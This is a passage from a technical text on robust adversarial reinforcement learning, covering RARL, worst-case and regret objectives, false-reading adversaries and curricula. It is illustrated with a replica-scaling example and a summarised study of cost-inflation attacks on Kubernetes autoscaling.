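This game also protects against modelling errors, because an error in the model acts like a disturbance that depends on the state of the system. Suppose a controller keeps errors below twice the size of any disturbance, and the flaw in the model turns every unit of error into 0.4 units of new disturbance. An initial error of 1 then leads to a disturbance of 0.4, which leads to an error of at most 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards zero. If the flaw returned 0.6 units instead, the errors could grow by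 a fifth each time. By the *small-gain theorem*, a controller with gain $g$ keeps the system stable under any stable feedback from error to disturbance with a gain below $1/g$.

Retries are an example of such feedback in a computing service. Suppose the simulator ignores them, but in reality every unserved request comes back in the next interval. If 300 new requests arrive each second and two replicas can serve only 200, then 100 requests a second go unserved in the first interval. The load rises to 400 in the second interval, leaving 200 unserved, and to 500 in the third. With four replicas, no request fails, so it doesn't matter that the simulator ignores retries.

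Morimoto and Doya brought this game to reinforcement learning in a conference paper, followed by a journal version in 2005. In their system, an actor learns the control, a disturber learns the worst disturbance, and a critic learns the values that both use. The actor gets extra reward for withstanding a larger disturbance, which is the counterpart of the charge in the equation above. They trained the system to swing up a simulated 1 kg pendulum. The resulting controller could also swing up a 3 kg pendulum with 30 times the friction, where a standard learned controller failed, but the standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) describes a deep-learning version for controlling quadrotor drones.

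Operations researchers reached a similar game through the *robust Markov decision process*, in which the possible environments in the set $\mathcal{P}$ differ in their transition probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates active research on these processes to the mid-2000s and explains them using two-player games. The correspondence is exact if an opponent can choose the worst probabilities separately for each state and action from a closed and convex set. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one action leads to a good outcome with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and another leads to the same outcome with a probability of exactly 0.7. The robust choice is the second action, because the opponent would set the uncertain probability to 0.6.

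### How RARL trains its two agents

These methods become impractical when there are too many states and actions to solve a game at every step. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by training two neural networks against each other. Their method, RARL, calls the agent to be made robust the protagonist. Training works as follows:

1. The program gives both policies random starting parameters.
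2. It freezes the adversary. Both agents act in the simulator, and after each batch of runs the program updates only the protagonist, towards higher reward.
3. It freezes the protagonist and collects new runs. Now it updates only the adversary, towards lower reward for the protagonist.
4. It returns to step 2 and repeats the cycle a set number of times.

The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The adversary learns by trial and error which disturbances are harmful, so nobody has to specify them. Pinto and colleagues considered a fixed adversary but expected the protagonist to overfit to that adversary's disturbances.

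In each phase one agent is frozen, so the other faces an opponent with a fixed policy. Garrido-Merchán notes that this makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, which any standard learning algorithm can handle. Pinto and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. They ran 100 cycles on the pole-balancing task and 500 on each of their other simulated robots.

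Alternating between the agents requires extra runs, because the data from each phase trains only one agent. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Jia and Choset, 2019) updates both agents from the same batch, which halves the number of runs. But then each agent learns against an opponent that changes with every update.

The adversary also need not have the same actions as the protagonist. Pinto and colleagues compare the symmetric case to a driving student and an instructor fighting over a car with dual controls. In a simulator, the adversary could also have what they call "super-powers", such as suddenly changing a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. In their experiments, it applied forces at points they had chosen to target the robot's weaknesses. On the one-legged Hopper, for example, it pushed the foot.

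For an application manager, such powers could include stopping machines or slowing the network. With control of the load only, and the numbers of the running example, the loop looks like this:

```
M = random manager policy
L = random load policy

repeat for N cycles:

    repeat K times:                      # L is frozen, M learns
        runs = simulate(M, L)
        update M to lower the average cost in runs

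    repeat K times:                      # M is frozen, L learns
        runs = simulate(M, L)
        update L to raise the average cost in runs

deploy M and discard L

simulate(M, L):
    for each interval:
        replicas = M(state)
        load     = L(state), limited to the range 200 to 400
        unserved = max(0, load - 100 * replicas)
        cost     = replicas + 3 * unserved / 100
        record state, replicas, load and cost
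        state    = next state of the simulated service
```

Both policies receive the same state, but neither receives the other's choice for the current interval. The adversary's budget is a limit on the load. Without it, the adversary could set the load to a million requests a second, and the manager would learn only that none of its actions help.

### Strength and the worst percentile

Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises an average, which can hide rare disasters, while a pure worst case can be far too cautious. Pinto and colleagues start from an objective in between, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). For a fraction $q$, it is the average return over the worst $q$ of all outcomes:

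$$\text{CVaR}_q=\mathbb{E}\left[R\mid R\le Q_q(R)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the return and $Q_q(R)$ is the value that $R$ falls below with probability $q$. In their version, the outcomes are the policy's expected returns in different possible environments, such as ones with different friction.

The same calculation works for single intervals in the running example. If surges come 10% of the time, two replicas cost 8 on average in the worst tenth of intervals, 5 in the worst fifth, and 2.6 over all of them. Four replicas always cost 4. A manager that optimises for the worst 20% of intervals should run four replicas, and one that optimises for the worst 50% should run two, which cost 3.2 on average over those intervals. The two options cost the same when the manager optimises for the worst 30%.

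Optimising CVaR directly requires finding the worst cases, for example by trying many values of mass and friction and keeping the runs that went badly. In RARL, the adversary does this search. Pinto and colleagues argue that limiting the adversary's force takes the place of choosing $q$. With no force, training is ordinary. More force makes the protagonist optimise for a lower percentile, but too much makes learning unstable or the task impossible.

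The link is exact when the budget instead limits how much the adversary can change probabilities. If it can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/q$, the result is the CVaR objective. With $q=0.3$, it can raise the surge probability from 10% to one third, the point at which four replicas become worthwhile. A limit on force does not convert to a percentile this way, and Pinto and colleagues do not give a conversion. A strong enough push can even produce situations that would never occur in any real environment and so do not belong to any percentile.

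### Why training can miss the equilibrium

The loop may never settle on the minimax policy, even in the running example. Suppose the adversary starts with surges in half of all intervals. Two replicas then cost 5 on average and four cost 4, so the manager learns to run four. The adversary now gets the same reward whatever it does, so its policy can drift. If surges fall to fewer than a third of intervals, the manager goes back to two replicas in its next phase, and the adversary then learns to surge more often again. An operator who stops training while the manager is in its two-replica phase ends up with that policy.

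*Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) describes the general problem. A finite game always has an equilibrium, but the objective $J$ is neither concave in the manager's policy nor convex in the adversary's, and alternating gradient steps often oscillate. The paper cites earlier work in which such steps diverged or cycled even in single-state games.

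Their remedy is to reward both players for acting at random and gradually shrink this bonus. In the running example, a small bonus would keep the adversary causing surges in about half of all intervals, since acting at random doesn't lower its payoff once the manager runs four replicas. That is above one third, so the manager stays at four. In general, Zeng and colleagues prove that the players' latest policies converge to an equilibrium of the original game, with an error that falls like $k^{-1/3}$ after $k$ steps. Cutting the error to a tenth can therefore take a thousand times as many steps.

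The proof applies to policies stored as tables, with a separate entry for every state and action. Neural networks share parameters between states, so improving the policy in one state can worsen it in another, and the tabular guarantee no longer holds. For general objectives of this form, *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (2022) cites results showing that even a local solution may not exist, and that finding one can be intractable.

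Networks also estimate values imperfectly. Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, bound the damage. If the value estimates are off by $\varepsilon$ and the solutions of the game at each step by $\varepsilon'$, the final policy can fall short of the optimum by up to

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon'$$

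The bound is $180\varepsilon+100\varepsilon'$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $19{,}800\varepsilon+10{,}000\varepsilon'$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Actual losses may be much smaller, but the bound is nearly useless as a guarantee for a manager that has to plan many intervals ahead.

Researchers are still working on these problems. *UACER* (2025) keeps RARL's alternating loop and tries to improve its convergence by combining several value estimates. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that an unrestrained adversary kept a simulated walking robot close to falling, where it learned little about walking. The attacks also made the two value-estimating networks disagree. Because the algorithm uses the lower estimate, its values became too pessimistic. Their method therefore weakens the adversary when the robot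 is close to falling and penalises disagreement between the networks.

### Model errors as disturbances

RARL aims to train robots that work outside the simulator, with or without an opponent. It argues that listing everything a simulator might get wrong is hopeless, but that many errors have the same effect as an extra force. For example, a floor with more friction than expected acts on a robot's foot like a push against the foot's direction of motion. A policy that can resist every such push should therefore cope with that floor too.

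A version of this argument is strictly valid. Suppose the simulator moves from state $s$ to $f(s,a)$ after action $a$, while the real system moves to $F(s,a)$. A disturbance of

$$w(s,a)=F(s,a)-f(s,a)$$

added to the simulator's prediction reproduces the real system exactly. If the adversary could have chosen this $w$ at every step, the policy cannot do worse in reality than it does against the worst adversary, provided the reward is the same.

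Suppose each replica handles 100 requests a second in the simulator but only 80 in reality. For a manager with $n$ replicas, this has the same effect as $20n$ extra requests a second in the simulator. For example, two real replicas at a load of 200 leave 40 requests a second unserved, as do two simulated replicas at a load of 240. Four real replicas can handle a load of 320, which corresponds to 400 in the simulator, the most the adversary could demand. The guaranteed cost of 4 therefore covers this error for real loads up to 320, even though the training didn't include slow replicas.

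The argument is weaker in practice because RARL does not train against every disturbance. The Hopper's adversary can only push the foot, with limited force, and it may not have found the most harmful pushes. The protagonist may not have reached the minimax policy either. Pinto and colleagues hypothesized that training against disturbances would also make a policy robust to changed conditions. They tested this by changing the robots' mass and friction, mostly with good results.

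Bounded disturbances of this kind can't reproduce some errors, such as those caused by a change in the action interface. Suppose the command "2" used to mean "run two replicas in total", but after a software update it means "add two replicas". A manager that keeps sending "2" now adds two replicas in every interval, and the bill grows without limit. No load between 200 and 400 has that effect. An adversary that could rewrite every command might imitate the update, but it could also block everything the manager does, and no policy would be robust against that.

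A missing measurement causes a different problem, because the service still behaves as the simulator predicts. Suppose a manager has learned to run two replicas when the load reading is 200 and four when it is 400. If the reading disappears and the monitoring software reports zero instead, the manager receives an input that never occurred in training. The load adversary could not have prepared it for this, because every reading in the game was correct. Training against the adversary does partly prepare the manager for late readings, because a surge that has not yet reached the readings looks, for one interval, like a surge that the adversary started after the manager's last observation. But in the simulator the next reading shows the surge, while a real delay can hide it for several intervals.

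The reward can also be wrong. If 100 unserved requests a second cost the business only 0.5 rather than 3, two replicas cost 3 in a surge and 2 otherwise, so they are better than four at either load. The adversary uses the same mistaken penalty as the manager, so training against it only makes the manager run too many replicas more consistently.

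## What the adversary may change and how strong it may be

An adversary that controls only the load cannot prepare a manager for false readings or failed machines. To cover those, the designer must also let the adversary alter readings and disable machines, and must set a separate budget for each.

### Measurements, workload and capacity

Besides the manager's actions, an adversary can disturb its measurements, the workload and the capacity of the machines. Each of these can go wrong in more than one way:

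| What the adversary sets | Typical budget | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a reading | Largest distance $\varepsilon$ from the true value | Noisy or faulty monitoring |
| Age of a reading | At most $d$ intervals | Slow monitoring |
| Number of requests | A maximum rate, or a multiple $K$ of normal traffic | Sudden popularity, or an attack |
| Mix of requests | Largest share of expensive requests | A new feature, or a change in user behaviour |
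| Number of working machines | At most $k$ failures at once | Crashes and power cuts |
| Speed of each machine | Largest fractional slowdown $\delta$ | Other customers' programs on the same machine |

A test belongs to level 2 if it exceeds the training budget in one row, and to level 3 if it moves to a different row.

Noise and delay both make readings wrong, but they need different budgets. Suppose a manager runs two replicas when the load reading is 200 and four when it is 400, and its readings are $d$ intervals old. When a surge starts, the manager keeps two replicas for $d$ intervals too long, at an extra cost of 4 per interval. When the surge ends, it keeps four for $d$ intervals too long, at an extra cost of 2 per interval, so the delay adds $6d$ per surge. Always running four replicas adds 2 per calm interval, which costs less overall if calm spells last less than $3d$ intervals.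 The manager would not learn this from training against noise of up to 20 requests a second, because the delayed reading is wrong by 200 at the start of a surge. Chen and colleagues also treat latency and observation errors as separate kinds of disturbance.

Changes in workload affect the service itself, but the usual readings may not reveal them. Suppose a service receives 200 requests a second, and a quarter of them switch to a type that takes five times as much work. The replicas then have as much work as they would at 400 of the original requests a second, but the request counter still shows 200.

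For capacity, the budget has to specify which machines can fail together. Suppose four replicas run on separate machines, two in each of two racks, at a load of 400 requests a second. An adversary that can stop one machine leaves 100 requests a second unserved, for a cost of 7. An adversary that can cut the power to one rack leaves 200 unserved, for a cost of 10. A budget based on the average failure rate would not distinguish these cases, since rare rack failures and frequent single failures can have the same average. Slow machines are usually less harmful than failed ones. With $\delta=0.2$, the four replicas leave 80 requests a second unserved, for a cost of 6.4.

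### A model of false readings

Researchers have studied false readings more thoroughly than the other two channels, although mostly on simulated robots and video games. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds a set $B(s)$ to the ordinary process, which contains the false states that the adversary may report when the true state is $s$. The adversary $\nu$ picks one of them, and the agent chooses its action from $\pi(a\mid\nu(s))$. The environment then continues from the true state. In their experiments the budget is

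$$B(s)=\{\hat s:\lVert \hat s-s\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\}$$

which means that the adversary may change every reading, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.

For a fixed policy, the value of each state under the worst false readings satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')\left[R_a(s,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Only the policy receives the false state $\hat s$. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this equation converges to the correct values, so evaluating a given policy is no harder than in an ordinary decision process.

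Finding the best policy is harder. Suppose the manager receives a load reading before it chooses the number of replicas. With a budget of 50, the reading is at most 250 in calm intervals and at least 350 in surges, so a manager that switches at 300 never makes a mistake. With a budget of 100, the adversary can report 300 in both cases, so the manager has to choose based on a reading that doesn't distinguish a calm interval from a surge.

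Suppose surges occur in 30% of intervals and $\gamma=0.9$. If the manager runs two replicas at a reading of 300, its expected discounted cost is 36.2 starting from a calm interval and 42.2 starting from a surge. If it runs four, the cost is 40 from either. Neither policy is better from both starting states, and mixing them lowers the cost from one only by raising it from the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that, among policies that use only the current reading, there may be none that is at least as good as every other from every state. They also show that a randomized policy can sometimes beat every deterministic one.

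There are two ways around this. One is to optimise an average over starting states, if their probabilities are known. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a policy that does this exists. In the example, running two replicas has an average cost of 38, which is lower than the average for four. The other is to assume that the best action is always the same in the false state as in the true one. Under that assumption, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that a single deterministic policy is optimal from every state. The example meets the assumption with a budget of 50, because two replicas are still better at a load of 250 and four at 350. It does not meet it with a budget of 100, because two are better at 200 but four are better at 300.

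Zhang and colleagues do not train a second agent. They add a penalty to the learning objective that grows with the largest change in the agent's action that any false state in $B(s)$ could cause. In support, they prove that the loss from false readings is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or cost in one step and $D$ is the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one. The bound justifies the penalty but guarantees very little. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a largest cost of 8, it comes to $1{,}456\,D$. A manager that paid 8 in every interval would have a total discounted cost of only 80, so the bound is useless once $D$ exceeds about 5%.

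The penalty worked much better in experiments. On the simulated robot Hopper, ordinary training scored 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty, the scores were 3,523 and 1,403. The gain was largest on Humanoid, a robot with 376 state variables, where the score rose from 884 to 6,074 under attack and from 5,271 to 6,624 without one.

The researchers also tried the more obvious method of attacking the readings during training. On Hopper, the final score even without an attack was 174 when they had attacked half of the training steps and 6 when they had attacked every step. Attacks that are too frequent or too strong can evidently prevent an agent from learning its task.

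### Learning the worst readings

Those training attacks used a fixed procedure based on the agent's own value estimates. A second paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), replaced that procedure with an adversary that learns. As in RARL, the adversary trains against a frozen agent, but its actions are changes to the readings. The adversary observes the true state, and a program clips the false readings to the permitted range. The adversary does not need access to the inside of the agent's network.

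Learned attacks were much stronger than earlier ones. On the four-legged robot Ant, the best earlier attack cut an ordinary agent's score from 5,687 to 268, roughly enough to stop the robot from moving. The learned attack cut the score to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

The paper's training method, ATLA, alternates between the two agents much as RARL does. The difference is that here the true state stays hidden from the agent even when the adversary's policy is fixed, so earlier readings can help. For example, if the load reading is 200 but the queue has grown for ten intervals, the load reading is probably false. The researchers therefore also trained agents with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. They trained 21 agents with each method and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell below gives the score without an attack and then the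 lowest score under six kinds of attack:

| Training method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Penalty only | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Learned adversary | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Learned adversary and memory | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Learned adversary, memory and penalty | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

A recurrent agent with ordinary training scored −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under attack, so memory alone did not help. On these two robots, training against the learned adversary alone also did worse under attack than the simpler penalty, but combining the two beat either one. A plausible reason is that they fix different weaknesses. The penalty keeps the network from reacting sharply to tiny changes in its input, while training against the adversary leads the agent to choose actions that are still safe if the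 readings are wrong.

Even these scores may be too favourable. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a weak one against another. An agent can therefore seem robust because nobody tuned the attackers for it. Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

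Other work makes the adversary faster to train, since learning a separate change for every reading is slow when there are hundreds. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a method called PA-AD, which first learns which action would hurt the agent most and then calculates false readings that push the agent towards that action. This should suit an application manager, which may have hundreds of readings but only three commands. Andam and colleagues do without a second agent. They calculate how far the permitted false readings could shift each action's probability, and then reweight ordinary training runs to estimate the return under attack.

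The budget is still a guess. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) replaces the fixed limit on false readings with a soft constraint. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the agent acts on false readings during training but computes its learning targets from the true states. This is easy in a simulator, which records the true load. However, the method also assumes a known $\varepsilon$ or a known upper bound on it, and few operators could say how wrong their monitoring might get.

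### An attacker who pays for traffic

The cost of an attack is a more natural limit on changes to the workload. *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability* (Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who sends useless traffic to a Kubernetes service so that the autoscaler adds capacity and the owner's bill rises.

The state in their model is a pair $(m,n)$, where $m$ is the number of machines in use and $n$ the number of requests being served or waiting. The defender can add one machine, remove one or do nothing. The attacker can stay idle or send $K$ times as much traffic as the ordinary customers do. The defender moves first and works out the cheapest scaling policy for ordinary traffic, without expecting an attack. Its costs include machines, late requests, dropped requests and any minimum charge for starting a machine. The attacker then finds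 the best response to that policy. Leaving out some scaling factors, its reward in each state is

$$R(s,a)=C(s,a)-a\,K\,C_A$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the defender's cost, $a$ is 1 during an attack and 0 otherwise, and $C_A$ is the price of one unit of attack power.

The last term makes the game non-zero-sum, because the defender doesn't gain what the attacker spends. This can change the defender's best choice. In the running example, a surge raises the cost of two replicas from 2 to 8. If causing a surge costs the attacker more than 6, a rational attacker never will, so the manager can run two replicas at a cost of 2. A manager trained against a zero-sum adversary would still run four, at a cost of 4. The H-infinity game also penalizes the opponent for its disturbances, but it stays zero-sum because the controller's objective includes the same term.

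Chamberlain and colleagues calculated when attacks are worthwhile. In one case the service had up to 12 small machines and room for 100 requests, and $K$ was 10. With billing by actual use, attacks became worthwhile only at 11 machines and 81 requests. With a minimum charge of one hour per machine, they became worthwhile at 6 machines and 64 requests. Under hourly charges, the defender's optimal policy was also never to switch off a machine, since it had already paid for the hour. With three large machines and a minimum charge, attacking was worthwhile in every state. With 64 small machines and no minimum charge, it was worthwhile only when 63 were running and 397 of the 400 places for requests were full.

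The attacker usually waits until the service is nearly full because of the model's assumed costs, which are all measured in energy. Attacking at $K=10$ costs 20 kilowatt-hours an hour, while running all 12 small machines costs 0.12. Without minimum charges, the cost of the extra machines can never offset the cost of the attack, so the attacker gains only from the penalties for late and dropped requests. An attacker with access to hijacked computers would have much lower traffic costs and might attack far earlier.

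The researchers also attacked a test shop on a real Kubernetes cluster managed by the HPA. The attacker sent two-minute bursts whenever the number of billed units was falling but still at least five. When ordinary traffic was bursty, the per-minute bill rose from 4.2 units to 4.5, 6.3 and 11.0 at $K=5$, 10 and 20. When ordinary traffic was random, it rose from 4.3 to 5.0, 5.7 and 7.1. In the random case, the strongest attack was less efficient than the weakest, with damage per unit of attack power and time falling from 0.35 at $K=5$ to 0.21 at $K=20$.

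As a defence, they made the HPA skip half of its scaling checks at random. Without an attack, this lowered the bill from 4.87 to 4.41 units, but it did not help at $K=20$, where the bill was 8.0 instead of 7.9. The saving may be noise, because the standard HPA's bill without an attack was 4.30 in the earlier experiment with the same kind of traffic.

No manager in this study learned from the attacks, and the authors point out that the results would differ if both sides kept responding to each other. The attacker's reward is the useful part for adversarial training, since it would keep a workload adversary from generating surges that nobody would pay for. But a news story can send a million visitors to a service at no cost to anyone, and a manager trained only against paying attackers may be badly prepared for that kind of surge.

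### When the adversary is too strong

A zero-sum adversary with too much power can make training useless. Suppose it can also cause an outage at normal load that adds 30 to the cost of the replicas, whatever the manager does. The table gives the cost in each case, with the regret in brackets. Regret is the cost minus the lowest cost possible under the same conditions.

| Replicas | Load 200 | Load 400 | Outage | Largest cost | Largest regret |
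|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (0) | 8 (4) | 32 (0) | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 (2) | 4 (0) | 34 (2) | 34 | 2 |

The minimax policy is now to run two replicas, since 32 is less than 34. The adversary always chooses the outage, so the manager never trains on surges and learns only that replicas waste money. In a real surge, its cost is therefore 8 instead of 4. Giving the adversary the power to cause outages changed the minimax policy from four replicas to two and made the manager less robust to surges, the one problem it could have mitigated.

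Four replicas is the best choice when the measure is regret. An outage is terrible, but no number of replicas would have prevented it, so it adds almost nothing to the regret. The adversary gains most by finding conditions that the manager handles badly but could have handled well.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the same failure in a simulated driving task. The learner had to merge onto a highway from a ramp, and the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 rounds, the zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane before the learner could enter it. The learner's reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there, and its final policy was to drive into the end of the ramp.

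### Estimating regret with a third agent

To calculate regret, the trainer needs the best possible result under each set of conditions, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates it with a third agent. An adversary sets the conditions, and two agents then attempt the same task separately. One is the protagonist, and the other, called the antagonist, serves as the standard of comparison. The estimated regret is

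$$\widehat{\text{regret}}=R_{\text{antagonist}}-R_{\text{protagonist}}$$

The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. In the example, if the protagonist and the antagonist both run two replicas, an outage costs each of them 32, so the adversary earns nothing. If the antagonist has learned to run four replicas during surges, a surge costs it 4 and the protagonist 8, so the adversary earns 4 by causing one.

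The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both agents still run two replicas in a surge, each incurs a loss of 8 and the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is 4. The adversary then gets no reward for causing surges, so neither agent gets the practice that would reveal the mistake. The estimate can be far too low but, on average, never too high, because the antagonist cannot beat the best possible policy. Huang and colleagues use a similar third agent, which they call an oracle, and update it several times per round to bring it closer to the best result for the current conditions. This takes extra training, and the oracle can still get stuck on a mediocre policy.

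Even when regret is measured exactly, some of it may be impossible to remove. The manager in the example has to choose before it knows the load, while the best result for each condition assumes that the load is known. If the manager runs four replicas two thirds of the time and two otherwise, its largest expected regret is 4/3, and no policy can reduce it further. The adversary can keep choosing conditions that produce this regret for as long as training lasts, even if the manager could still improve in other conditions.

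### Letting the manager commit first

Huang and colleagues also change the order of play. In practice, an operator chooses a policy and then deploys it into whatever conditions arise. They therefore model training as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the protagonist commits to a policy first and the adversary responds to it. The protagonist maximises its own return, and the adversary maximises

$$\kappa\,(-R)+(1-\kappa)\,V^{*}$$

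where $R$ is the protagonist's return and $V^{*}$ is the best return possible under the conditions that the adversary chose. At $\kappa=1$ this is the zero-sum adversary, at $\kappa=0.5$ it maximises regret, and at $\kappa=0$ it makes conditions as easy as possible.

With the costs in the table, the manager should run four replicas if $\kappa$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and two otherwise. At $\kappa=0.4$, the adversary would respond to two replicas with a surge, at a cost of 8, and to four with a normal load, at a cost of 4. At $\kappa=0.6$, it would respond to either with an outage, so the manager should run only two. At exactly 0.5, a normal load and an outage are equally good responses to four replicas, and the result depends on which one the adversary picks.

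Unlike in RARL, the protagonist's update takes the adversary's response into account. If $\theta$ stands for the protagonist's parameters, $\psi$ for the adversary's, $f$ for the protagonist's expected return and $r^{*}(\theta)$ for the adversary's best response, the protagonist follows the total derivative

$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{dr^{*}}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}$$

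RARL uses only the first term, which treats the adversary as fixed. The second term accounts for how the adversary would respond to the update. Calculating it requires second derivatives, and the work grows with the square of the number of parameters, which could make the method very slow for large networks.

On the highway task, the researchers used $\kappa=0.5$ and trained five policies per method. Their learner got away from the other car by moving into the middle lane and then immediately into the left lane. It outperformed both ordinary and zero-sum training by a large margin when they varied the other car's aggressiveness from 0 to 10.

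A second test is closer to an application manager's problems. In the game LunarLander, the adversary delayed the learner's commands by 0 to 10 steps and could change the delay at every step. The researchers then tested with constant delays, and their method did best at 0 to 3 steps. Beyond 4 steps, every method scored too low for a meaningful comparison. Learners trained with a $\kappa$ of 0.4 or 0.5 coped well with different delays, those trained with 0 were not robust, and those trained with 0.6 or 1 were too cautious. Replicas that start late are a similar problem for a manager, although a lander has to correct its course many times a second and a manager can often wait.

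### Raising the strength gradually

Instead of changing what the adversary aims for, a designer can start with a weak adversary and strengthen it as the protagonist improves. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, do this by making the adversary act partly at random. Their method, QARL, gives the adversary a policy of the form

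$$\nu(b\mid s)\propto e^{-Q(s,b)/\tau}$$

where $Q(s,b)$ is the protagonist's expected return after adversary action $b$. This is the softmax rule with the sign reversed. At a very high temperature $\tau$, the adversary acts at random. Training is then close to *domain randomisation*, in which conditions vary randomly and no adversary chooses them. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, the adversary becomes fully rational and always picks the most harmful action.

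QARL draws $\tau$ from a probability distribution and gradually shifts the distribution towards zero. Each shift must be small and must keep the protagonist's expected return above a set threshold, so the adversary improves only as fast as the protagonist can handle.

The researchers tested QARL on 15 simulated control tasks. They measured performance against a new adversary trained against the finished protagonist, and robustness to changed conditions, such as mass and friction, without an adversary. The figures are relative to ordinary training:

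| Method | Against a new adversary | Under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Gradually increasing force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The second row shows the paper's own comparison method, which uses the same kind of curriculum but raises the adversary's maximum force instead of its rationality. It did worse than ordinary training on both measures, so a gradual increase in difficulty is not enough alone. One possible reason is that a partly random adversary gives the protagonist more varied practice than a weak but rational one, which pushes in the same harmful direction every time. In a maze with side wind, the QARL agent also withstood winds four times as strong as in training, a level 2 test that RARL failed.

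QARL would not fix the outage example, though. If the manager runs two replicas and $\tau=10$, the adversary already causes an outage about 88% of the time and a surge only 8%. As $\tau$ falls further, surges disappear from training. The threshold on the protagonist's return might stop this process early, but the designer would have to set it at the right level. A curriculum helps when a strong adversary is too difficult at first but manageable later. If no manager can cope with the adversary's strongest action, the designer has to remove that action or use a different objective, such as regret.

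*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) adjusts the size of the disturbance continuously. It builds on the noise variant of Tessler and colleagues' method, in which the environment executes a weighted average of the agent's action and the adversary's. In the paper's trial of fixed weights on simulated robots, an adversary weight of 0.2 lowered some robots' scores in normal conditions but mostly helped when the robots' mass changed. A weight of 0.01 kept the normal score but gave less protection.

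Their method, A2P, therefore starts at 0.1 and changes the weight during training. It measures the distance $d$ between the agent's action and the adversary's, and compares it with a running average $\bar d$ of earlier distances:

$$\varepsilon\leftarrow\varepsilon+c\,\operatorname{sgn}(\bar d-d)\,\sigma(|\bar d-d|)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the adversary's weight, $c$ is a step size and $\sigma$ is a function that scales the change. In this formula, the weight rises when the two actions are closer together than usual and falls when they are further apart. This contradicts the paper's written explanation, in which the method weakens the attack when the actions are close.

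The researchers tested A2P on four robots, each with 121 combinations of mass and friction. They report that it beat both ordinary training and a fixed weight on all four, but they show this mainly in colour charts. In a separate test on Hopper, they attacked the readings, which the adversary had never changed during training. With their preferred setting for the running average, the score fell from 3,043 to 2,621. They give no score for ordinary training under the same attack, so it is hard to tell how much of this robustness came from A2P.

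More recent methods also weaken or delay the adversary early in training. Andam and colleagues raise the limit on false readings step by step, because their estimates of the return under attack become unstable if the attacked policy differs too much from the normal one. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, first tune the agent with supervised learning so that it avoids catastrophic failures, and only then begin adversarial training. An application manager could similarly start by imitating an existing autoscaler. It could then run the service in ordinary conditions before adversarial training began, but it would also start out reacting late to surges, as the autoscaler does.

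## Whether a controller trained against one adversary withstands another

A manager can learn to beat the adversary it trained with and still lose to another that has exactly the same powers. Take the earlier game in which the manager places one spare replica in data centre A or B, the adversary sends a surge to one of them, and a miss costs 3. Now let the agents take turns learning, as in RARL, with each switching to its best response to the other's latest policy:

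| Phase | Who learns | Surge hits | Spare is at | Cost per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | A | A | 0 |
| 2 | Adversary | B | A | 3 |
| 3 | Manager | B | B | 0 |
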